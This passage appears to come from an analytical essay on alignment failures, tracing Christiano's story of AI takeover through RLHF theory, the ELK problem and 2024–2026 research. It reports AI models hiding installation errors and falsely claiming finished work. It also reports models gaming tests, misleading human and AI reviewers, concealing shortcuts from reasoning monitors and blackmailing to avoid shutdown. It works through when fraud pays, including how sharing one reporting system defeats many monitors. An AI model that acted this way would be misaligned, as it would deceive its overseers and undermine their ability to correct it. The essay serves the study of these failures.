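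In the opposite fault, which the paper calls overjustification, the policy reduces the underestimation error but does less good. The paper gives the example of a PhD student with a one-hour weekly meeting. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Instead, the student goes through the work in so much detail that the adviser is better informed but no time is left for planning.

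By the main theorem, RLHF must produce at least one of these faults whenever its best policy is not the truly best one. More exactly, a policy that is best by R but not by V must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by V but not by R.

This follows from the definitions. For any policy, average R minus average V equals average overestimation error minus average underestimation error. The policy that is best by R has a higher R and a lower V than the other, so its difference between R and V is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower. If overestimation is higher, the higher R makes it deceptive inflation, and if underestimation is lower, the lower V makes it overjustification.

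The theorem gives the direction of the errors but not their size. They could be as small as a student talking too long or as large as a looted city. It also concerns the best possible policies under unlimited feedback, which no real training run reaches. The gap would vanish if people knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about how the world works, because their ratings would then be right on average. People in the April 2021 story are far from this, since they know almost nothing about how their machines choose.

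The paper also has a simple example of deceptive inflation, in which an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, including a graphics driver and CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards any error messages. The user sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the failure. A user who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the silent log to one that shows an error, and RLHF then trains the agent to hide its errors. When Lang and colleagues ran the example with a simulated user, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion their formula predicted.

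Lang and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the learning algorithm what the user can and can't see. In three of four versions of their examples, the agent learned the truly best behavior where ordinary RLHF had not. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback can reveal that the user values the two cases differently. The researchers' theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

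### One machine or the whole system

Andrew Critch, whose story had prompted Christiano to publish, asked Christiano what "outer" in the title referred to. He wanted to know whether the whole ecosystem of machines was misaligned or individual machines were, and if so which ones. Critch found the usual definition, which refers to the goals of a system's designers, hard to apply to a world of many interacting systems with many owners. He also suspected that the confusion led people to expect too much from alignment, as though aligning each machine would be enough to make the world safe.

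Christiano replied that every machine in the story is misaligned, meaning that it isn't trying to do what its operator wants. His test was whether a machine does things that it can easily tell go against its operator's wishes. The machines that protect the sensor network fail this test when they leave openings for attackers, and the machines that hack the cameras fail it because nobody cares about happy pictures for their own sake. The watchdogs fail it too, because an aligned watchdog would explain to people, as well as it could, how the sensors were likely to fail and advise them on what to do.

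Critch could reply that something like a Ponzi scheme takes many machines. Christiano accepted this, but he thought one could still find the fault in individual machines. For example, one system in the scheme writes financial statements. It considers many possible statements and picks one that will keep an auditor from looking closely, although it can predict that the client would object. Each machine gets what it is trying to get, a world that looks good in hindsight. None of them is a machine that tried to help people but failed because of how the others behaved.

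This is a good answer for the story as Christiano wrote it. A system that can model an auditor well enough to mislead one can surely predict that its client would object. The test is harder to apply to a machine that orders parts for another factory and has no information about what they are for. Christiano's claim that every machine is misaligned covers such cases only because he assumed that all the machines have the same objective. In a real economy, many systems might be too narrow to predict anyone's objections, and Critch's question would arise again.

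The difference affects where to intervene. If the fault lies in each machine, changing what individual machines are trying to do would prevent this catastrophe. Christiano believed it would, but he did not think it would prevent every catastrophe that AI might cause or worsen. One reader who compared the two stories thought that both required failures of alignment and coordination, and that fixing either failure would make both stories much less plausible.

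Christiano conceded that he had no precise definition of outer or inner alignment, and that it was a bit weird to call a story about the world an "outer" failure, since people build most systems without any method that separates the two steps. He had put "outer" in parentheses to flag his assumption that the machines' aims are natural extensions of their training. He considered that assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story, and suggested that readers ignore the word if they didn't find it useful.

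### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF could teach a model to mislead the people who judge it. They trained two small language models of about seven billion parameters each, then asked people to check the models' work.

The first model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The second wrote short Python programs. Wen and colleagues already knew which outputs were correct in both tasks, so they could compare V with R directly. They used two reward models for the questions. One was trained to imitate people who had judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from the preferences of users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The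 reward for a program depended only on whether it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A pilot study had found that human checkers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with knowledge of Python, who had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more when they judged correctly. After RLHF, the model's outputs were barely more correct, but the judges approved more of them and made more mistakes.

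| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing at random. The judges were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

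The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. The question-answering model invented statistics and quoted selectively from the passage, and it contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges gave up reading it and ran tests instead. In one case, its program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but usually failed a judge's first test.

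Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the gap between R and V was the cause.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The original experiment may still show what a badly flawed reward can do to human judges, but it is poor evidence that standard RLHF had this effect in 2024.

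### Unfinished work and cheating in 2026

By 2026, attention had shifted from short answers to long tasks. Redwood Research based its April essay on one researcher's heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two models from the AI company Anthropic. On large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They listed many accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what was missing.

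In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

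The models rarely volunteered a failure, but they usually admitted it when asked. In one case, a model merging several solutions to a problem didn't clearly mention that one of them had got its excellent score by cheating, though it acknowledged this at once when questioned. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult task. The researcher saw much more brazen cheating from it than from Opus 4.5, but this might be largely because the work had shifted toward tasks that make cheating more likely.

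Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers, occasionally even when the researcher had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Work that involved cheating could also get better reviews than honest work because it looked better, even though it accomplished less. This is a small-scale example of the staged plan beating the honest one, with an AI helping to judge.

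Redwood Research calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check work during training. That fits Christiano's account of the objective, but the motives look less tidy than in his story. The essay describes a mix of habits that scored well in training, without coherent long-term goals or deliberate sabotage. It generally reports no clear cases of intentional lying, though it describes a model that falsely declared a checklist complete because the software would not let it stop otherwise.

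One person's experience is limited evidence, particularly since this person was pushing the models to the limits of their abilities and could not always tell a misleading report from an honest mistake. Redwood Research gave about a 70 percent chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on comparable work, and about a 45 percent chance that they would be almost gone. It was more pessimistic about tasks where even experts disagree on what counts as good work. Companies might train their models on real use, where the reward could depend on whether anyone ever catches a shortcut. That would bring training closer to the hindsight objective of the April 2021 story.

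## Why each repair works and why the repairs run out

If an AI company cuts a model's reward whenever a customer later catches it taking a shortcut, the model will learn to avoid the shortcuts that customers catch. People in the April 2021 story repeatedly make repairs of this kind, and the repairs work. Christiano argues in five steps that they would eventually stop working.

1. People can penalize a fraud that they discover later.
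2. Machines trained this way learn to avoid frauds that people will discover. For a time, that means avoiding nearly all fraud.
3. People can test a new sensor or audit only against something they can already measure.
4. To extend oversight to a new kind of danger, a person has to think of the danger or recognize a true description of it, and this is slow.
5. The automated world changes faster than people can do this.

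Few people would dispute that penalties help at first. The argument depends more on whether new sensors are limited in the way Christiano describes, and whether people with AI help would be as slow as he supposes.

### The price of discovery

In the invented example of the city, the honest plan earned a rating of 8 and the staged plan earned 10. Suppose people now keep investigating after they give the rating, and replace the 10 with -100 if they discover the staging. If q is the chance that they discover it, the staged plan earns on average 10(1 - q) - 100q, or 10 - 110q. This is more than 8 only if q is below 2/110, about 1.8 percent, so honest work is the better plan even if investigators miss 98 staged cities out of 100.

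That is why the early frauds in the story are easy to fix. A repair only has to raise the chance of discovery above a low threshold. But the machine gets better at hiding fraud, which lowers the chance again, as in this invented sequence.

| Stage | Chance of discovery | Average rating of the staged plan | Plan the search picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on messages from the city | 1% | 8.9 | Staged |
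| People add satellites | 5% | 4.5 | Honest |
| The machine's skill halves the chance | 2.5% | 7.25 | Honest |
| The machine's skill halves it again | 1.25% | 8.6 | Staged |

Raising the penalty to -1,000 lowers the bar to about 0.2 percent, and the machine's skill would have to halve the chance of discovery roughly three more times to get under it. However, this assumes that investigators never condemn an honest city. If they wrongly condemn 1 percent of honest cities, the heavier penalty hurts the honest plan too. The bar is then 2.8 percent with a penalty of -100 and 1.2 percent with a penalty of -1,000, and no penalty can bring it below 1 percent. Past a certain point, harsher punishment has little effect, and people need better investigations.

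The bar also depends on how well honest work scores. If the honest plan scores h, the staged plan scores higher on average when q is below (10 - h)/110. For a task that no one can do honestly, h might be 0, and cheating then scores higher on average unless people catch it more than 9 percent of the time. Real models often cheat on such tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites company figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

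By the same formula, if the machine gets so good at protecting the city that honest work earns 9.8, the bar falls below 0.2 percent. A machine whose honest work improves quickly enough might therefore never reach the point where fraud is the better strategy. Christiano's argument depends on skill at faking improving faster than honest work. His point that a sensor reading is easier to fake than to make true gives some reason to expect this in very capable machines, but it does not settle which improves faster before then.

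Another problem is that the penalty rewards a machine for avoiding discovery, which it can do by hiding fraud as well as by not committing it. In examples published by OpenAI, a model told not to write code considered doing so anyway, since there seemed to be no penalty. It then reasoned that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. On an impossible coding task, a model wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. These are single examples and don't show how common such reasoning is. But a person who saw only the first model's behavior could not have told whether it obeyed because the code would be seen or for a better reason.

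### A hundred cameras

Christiano's narrator is reassured that a hundred other cameras cover any spot where someone might tamper with one. This is reasonable as long as the cameras fail independently. If each has only a 5 percent chance of noticing a fraud, the chance that all hundred miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so together they catch about 99.4 percent of frauds.

Independent cameras add a lot of safety even when each one is poor. To get the combined chance of being noticed under the 1.8 percent bar, a machine would have to cut each camera's chance of noticing from 5 percent to about 0.018 percent, a factor of more than 250.

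If all hundred cameras report through one system, and a machine can corrupt that system with a 1 percent chance of being noticed, the whole array catches 1 percent of frauds. The staged plan then becomes better than the honest one. Adding another nine hundred cameras to the same system would change nothing. A second reporting system would help if it were independent of the first. With the same 1 percent chance of detection, it would raise the total to 1.99 percent, just enough to make the honest plan better again.

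The number of sensors matters much less than the number of separate things a machine would have to corrupt. In the story, this second number is hard to know and probably small, because machines with the same kind of training built most of the communications network and its sensors. A government could guard against this by keeping some older instruments and human inspectors off the network. That would work for as long as the inspectors understood what they were looking at. Christiano does not discuss the option at length.

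### Testing a sensor for an unknown danger

People in the story can still ask their machines to design better sensors. But near the end of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano objects that every new sensor or protection "must optimize some metric we can already measure".

Suppose engineers must choose between two designs for a monitoring system. They can check whether each design agrees with the cameras they already trust, and they can plant a hundred frauds of known kinds and count how many each design catches. Neither test gives a design extra credit for being able to catch a kind of fraud nobody has thought of. A machine that optimizes for having its design chosen gains nothing by including that ability, and might gain something by leaving it out.

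People can train systems to catch a deception once someone has thought of it. For example, an inspector might realize that a factory could hide weapon parts among ordinary components, and that the weight of its outgoing freight would then not match its orders. People can then plant mismatched shipments, score systems on finding them, and train the systems on those scores. Machines can do nearly all of this work. Christiano thinks it will still be slow to come up with the idea, or to recognize that an idea from a machine describes a real danger.

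Christiano's claim may be too strong, because people have often trusted instruments beyond the range where they could check them. An astronomer can point a telescope at a distant tower, walk to the tower to check the image, and then trust what the telescope shows on the Moon. This is reasonable because the astronomer understands how lenses work and has no reason to think they work differently for the Moon, so a direct test isn't needed. People in the April 2021 story have lost that kind of understanding, and a sensor built by a capable machine might well behave differently where nobody can check it. Research that let people understand how such sensors work would therefore weaken his third step, even if people still could not follow the rest of the economy.

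### Falling behind without noticing

Whether people's good ideas come too slowly depends on how fast the machines improve. Suppose that once a year someone has an idea that multiplies the chance of discovery by five, while the machines' growing skill halves it every six months. The chance still rises, because the halving divides it by only four each year. If the chance halves every four months instead, it is divided by eight each year, and it falls overall. A chance that starts at 5 percent is then 3.1 percent after one year, 2 percent after two and 1.2 percent after three.

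In this example, the machine does honest work for two years and switches to staging during the third. People have a success every year, because each new idea makes fraud easier to catch than it would otherwise have been. When the machine switches, the main visible change is that the city's rating rises from 8 to 10.

However, the story has a difficulty here, because fraud becomes worthwhile for one machine much earlier than fraud everywhere could stay hidden. If a thousand cities each run a separate machine, and all of them switch to staging at a 1.2 percent chance of discovery, people will discover about twelve staged cities. That would cause a scandal and a new round of repairs. For an even chance that none of the thousand is discovered, the chance of discovery in each city would have to be below 0.07 percent.

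Christiano can get past this difficulty in two ways. The machines may become skilled enough to pass from the first point to the second before people can respond, or the cities may share the systems that would reveal a fraud, so that people discover either all of the staging or none of it. Without one of these, the example ends up closer to the version he thought more likely, in which things go visibly wrong and institutions fail to deal with it.

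### Hackability

In September 2021 Sammy Martin, who had been working with Clarke to compare stories of AI takeover, called this part of the problem the "hackability" of alignment, meaning the extent to which short-term fixes are enough to make AI systems behave well in all the situations they will actually meet. A fix requires someone to notice the misbehavior early and then find and apply a correction, and either task can become too hard.

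Martin thought the danger was greatest at an intermediate level. If fixes work all the way, people can make AI safe by patching it. If fixes hardly work at all, accidents keep happening, and he hoped this would persuade people to slow down. In between, fixes work at first. Each one solves the problem at hand and gives people confidence, so they deploy more systems and hand over more decisions. By the time the fixes stop working, the systems are more capable and people depend on them more.

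He placed the April 2021 story in this range, with lower hackability than part one of the 2019 essay, because people in it try many more repairs and still end up worse off. He also saw a strong case that the real world is heading for the same range unless someone makes a breakthrough, since the best workable method so far is to train systems to make things look good to human judges. But he allowed that the methods that produce the most useful AI might also be easy to correct.

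Martin and Clarke added that competent patching can postpone failure to a more dangerous time. If people punish every visible misdeed and change nothing else, the resulting systems may behave well only when they expect to be caught. People would then have fewer accidents to learn from, and in an extreme case perhaps almost none. If AI systems could plan far ahead from the start, the factory and its auditors would foresee that someone would eventually expose their collusion, and would wait until they were more capable.

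People still have reason to fix small frauds, because postponement also gives them more time to work on alignment. Whether a patch helps in the long run depends on how they use that time. If they use it only to deploy more machines, Martin and Clarke are right to worry.

### AI help with alignment

Human thought is the slowest part of Christiano's argument, and Wei Dai asked in the comments why safety researchers in the story would not use AI to do more of the thinking needed to improve alignment. They could use debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, or simply ask several AI advisers to propose better training methods and criticize one another's proposals. Dai did not expect this to end well either. He thought a series of "improved" methods would probably lock in a wrong answer to some philosophical question, or fail in another way much subtler than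 the one in the story.

Christiano replied that the researchers do use AI like this, but that it wasn't clear whether it would change the main dynamic. Dai then suggested that the story should mention what happened when they tried. Christiano concedes in his notes that he left the subject out, although powerful AI assistants would be doing a huge amount of alignment work in such a world. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would not be very tractable. Much would depend on how well people used the assistants and how well they recognized and adopted good ideas. In another reply, he said it was more likely that people would have enough time for AI systems to solve alignment, or to help the world organize itself differently.

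Christiano assumes in the story that AI assistance fails, but he would bet against that. Nobody could test the assumption in 2021. By 2026 AI systems were doing alignment research, and the results show fairly clearly which kinds of repair they can speed up.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. For each kind, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their scores. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The agents could not see the test questions. The researchers used a further benchmark, unknown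 to the agents, to check whether the improvement was real.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior and beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark every time. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, giving them up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

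This is good evidence that AI can make the early kind of repair much faster. It is less relevant to the later steps of Christiano's argument, because people had already identified all ten problems and built tests for them. When the agents worked toward only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize, much as a hundred cameras on one network give little protection. Someone had to choose several tests different enough that a trick for one would not work on the others.

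The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. A few hid a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would approve their code, much as the factory deceived its auditors, though on a smaller scale. The 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the researchers had anticipated or could recognize.

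Bowkis and colleagues worry about research for which no such tests exist. They call these tasks hard to supervise, meaning that there are no clear criteria for success and human judgment is systematically flawed. An important example is estimating, from a large body of experiments, how likely it is that the next AI system is pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that even if the AI researchers sabotage nothing, the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong.

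Part of their argument resembles Christiano's. If training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Another part is the problem of the hundred cameras. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of being mistaken about whether a system is safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, but it could be 10 percent if all ten rest on the same assumption. Copies of one AI model share training and blind spots, so a thousand studies by such copies may provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

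Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light until later experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to abandon the idea. Nobody came to harm while physicists were wrong about it, but people might discover a mistake about a sufficiently powerful AI only after releasing it. This argument is a persuasive account of why such research is risky, but it does not measure how often AI researchers make such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many of the current ones are still fairly easy to catch. They see two main ways forward. Researchers could break hard tasks into parts that people can judge, or they could train AI on tasks people can judge and rely on what it learns to carry over to the rest.

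### Training on cases and on reasons

Researchers can now study whether training carries over. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to repair this.

Researchers first tried the most direct repair. They wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, collected about 10,000 responses in which the model declined to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

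However, training on cases like these did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models without that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. In terms of the five steps, the training made a sensor unreliable, because a low blackmail rate stopped being evidence of good behavior in general once the company trained on the same kind of case.

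A less direct repair worked better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which an AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma but was never under temptation itself. The model matched the best test results with about a tenth as much data as the first attempt used, and it also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

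*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. The researchers first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then trained them all on the same examples. Models trained on documents about different specifications learned different values. A set of good examples is consistent with many lessons, and the explanation affects which one the model learns.

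This is the best evidence against the pessimistic reading of Christiano's fourth step. If a model can learn why fraud is wrong and apply that to new cases, people don't have to think of every fraud in advance. But people can confirm that the lesson carried over only with tests they have thought of, and these experiments used models much weaker than the machines in the story. A model could also learn to produce reasons its trainers like. Kutasov and colleagues' results make that less likely as a full explanation, since the behavior improved on tests quite unlike the training, but don't rule it out in untested situations.

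### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a useful sensor because people or other AI systems can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. Someone who watched only the words would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

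If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty made the cheating harder to discover without reducing it.

This was a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Under this policy, Google gives up one use of the sensor, penalizing what it shows, to keep it accurate. Google had this option because someone there could still look at the solutions and see that the reasoning no longer matched them.

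## Why real warnings cannot be told from false ones

People in the April 2021 story depend on AI systems to tell them which developments are dangerous. When those systems disagree, people cannot tell which one is right. Google could check its model's written reasoning against the solutions, but people in the story have nothing comparable.

### Auditors whose answers never change

In the story, training has rewarded ordinary auditors for keeping things calm and skeptical auditors for finding trouble, so the ordinary ones never report a problem and the skeptical ones always do. Because each kind gives the same answer for every factory, its reports provide no evidence about whether a particular factory has a problem.

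Suppose one factory in ten secretly makes weapons. A skeptical auditor condemns all ten, so a condemned factory is still only 10 percent likely to be a threat. The watchdogs are more useful at first, because people act only on warnings they find convincing, and a real danger is easier to explain convincingly than an imaginary one. In this example, that advantage gradually disappears.

| Period | Weapons factories that get a convincing warning | Harmless factories that get one | Chance that a convincing warning is real |
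|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Middle | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Late | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Real dangers become harder to explain, and the watchdogs get better at making false ones convincing. Both changes are gradual, so there is no clear point at which people should stop listening to the warnings.

It is hard to reward watchdogs only for true warnings, because acting on a warning often destroys the evidence of whether it was true. If people close a factory and nothing bad happens, they can't tell whether they prevented an attack or shut down a harmless pump maker. They could instead plant weapons in a few factories and reward the watchdogs that find them, but such tests, like new sensors, cover only dangers that people have already thought of.

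### An inspector with something to gain

One reader asked Christiano why some inspector AI would not expose the plot to earn an enormous reward. Seizing the world's cameras without a mistake would take a great deal of preparation, and a single AI could ruin the plan by reporting it, however well the others cooperated.

Christiano replied that if people could understand the exposure, they would not need a conflict among the machines to get it, because they would already have trained some systems to explain risks to them. The story therefore requires a plan that does not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch in it.

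He suggested that such a plan might involve tiny machines, or many interacting computer systems, that behave in ways too complicated for people to work out. Checking the plan by simulation or experiment might require too many resources without leaps of intuition that only machines can make. Or the plan might include new AI systems, designed by other AI systems, that people can judge only by predictions of what they will do.

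He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations. He thought events would eventually become this hard to follow, but he expected people to have more time first.

The assumption that real warnings cannot be told from false ones is stronger than it looks. The machines in the story put security flaws into the cameras, and an inspector that knew about a flaw could demonstrate it instead of explaining it. For example, it could make a camera show an elephant in an empty room in front of witnesses, which anyone would understand. For the plot to work, the inspectors must be unable to find or use the flaws, or the flaws must work only in some combination that nobody can demonstrate on a small scale.

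Demonstrations could also lose their force, as the watchdogs' warnings did. If a clever enough machine can fool any camera under some conditions, fooling one more doesn't show that anyone plans to fool them all. But people who had seen the elephant would at least know not to rely on the cameras, and in the story people still rely on them.

### Facts that training cannot reach

Christiano had described the underlying difficulty in 2020. A model's calculations may depend on an event nobody can see, even though no available training signal would make the model report it. He called facts about such events inaccessible information.

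His definition starts with two ways of getting a fact out of a model. People can train the model to predict facts they can check. The simplest model that predicts those facts may also predict others they can't check. For example, a model trained to predict tomorrow may also predict next month. A fact is accessible if people can reach it by some chain of these two steps, and inaccessible otherwise.

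Christiano illustrated the difference with pairs of questions. People can check what Alice says but not what she is thinking, what a bank statement shows but not how much money they really have, and what the news shows about a place 5,000 miles away but not what is happening there. Predicting the first item in each pair well may require working out a lot about the second.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it learns to predict them accurately many days ahead. The network may contain something equivalent to the law of gravity, but it outputs only a list of positions.

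People could try to train a model to put such knowledge into words by rewarding answers that are correct where they can check and plausible everywhere else. A model could score well by reporting what it has worked out, or by giving whatever answer it predicts will most please its trainers. A weak model might predict this badly and do better by reporting honestly. But a model that understands its trainers well will score at least as high with the second method, because it can still give the true answer whenever that scores best. The second method may also be simpler, since the model never has to translate its own calculations into words.

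Christiano compared relying only on checkable facts to running a company entirely by experiments on easily measured quantities. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and it would lose to competitors that took these into account. He also argued that people who want a good future need one particular kind of fact, whether a plan will leave them flourishing, while a machine can be dangerous if it can measure progress toward almost any long-term goal that rewards gaining influence.

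He admitted that the argument was informal and that there was a reasonable chance of finding a solution in one of its gaps.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this worry into a definite technical problem. It uses an example about a burglary.

An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery. Like the unaligned benchmark, the AI uses a predictor network to generate the video that would follow from a series of actions, and a search to pick actions whose video people would rate highly. Some plans stop a thief, while others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The owner can't always tell these plans apart.

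The predictor has information that the owner lacks. Suppose a thief will put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts from this that the camera will show a diamond. The picture must then play some part in its calculations. So the engineers add a second output, which Christiano and his coauthors call the reporter. Its job is to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and it can use the predictor's internal calculations to do so.

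To train the reporter, the engineers need questions whose answers they know. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on those cases. They then hope it will also answer honestly when a much stronger AI is in charge.

Christiano and colleagues explore what might go wrong by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of possible facts with arrows showing which facts influence which. The person's network has an entry for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have an entry for what is at each point in space.

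The engineers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond, and fills in the person's entry. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is it there? | In the training data |
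|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief covers the lens with an obvious fake | A bad picture of a diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect copy | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give identical answers in the first three rows, so they get the same score. The owner cares about the fourth row, but the engineers can't add it to the training data because they would mislabel it. If they have mislabeled even 10 of 1,000 examples, the human simulator scores 1,000 by copying the mistakes, while the direct translator scores 990.

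If the reporter is a human simulator, it would help the owner no more than the ordinary auditors, because it would give a reassuring answer about a plan that fools a person.

ARC's method was a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. In one round, the builder has a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software and the trusted person exploits one. An observer who thinks of only a few others will miss it, so a reporter that gives the observer's answer will be wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred. That reporter would get a perfect score in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

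The builder can next propose that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent may find knowledge using fewer resources than science needs to explain it. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds might take much less compute than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. The explanation could then arrive too late, or require more resources than anyone with competitors could spend.

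Like Christiano's earlier stories, these counterexamples show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterward, leaving no time to develop another.

Early the next year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, $274,000 in awards, and a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One family relies on the fact that the truth often changes smoothly when beliefs do not. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. What happens to the diamond is nearly the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches its answer from "gone" to "safe". Engineers could penalize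 a reporter for such jumps. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too, because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes.

### A hidden sensor

One reader proposed installing a second sensor whose readings the predictor is not trained to predict. People would check those readings before labeling the training cases. A machine that faked the first camera's readings would have no reason to fake the second sensor's, so people might catch tampering they would otherwise miss.

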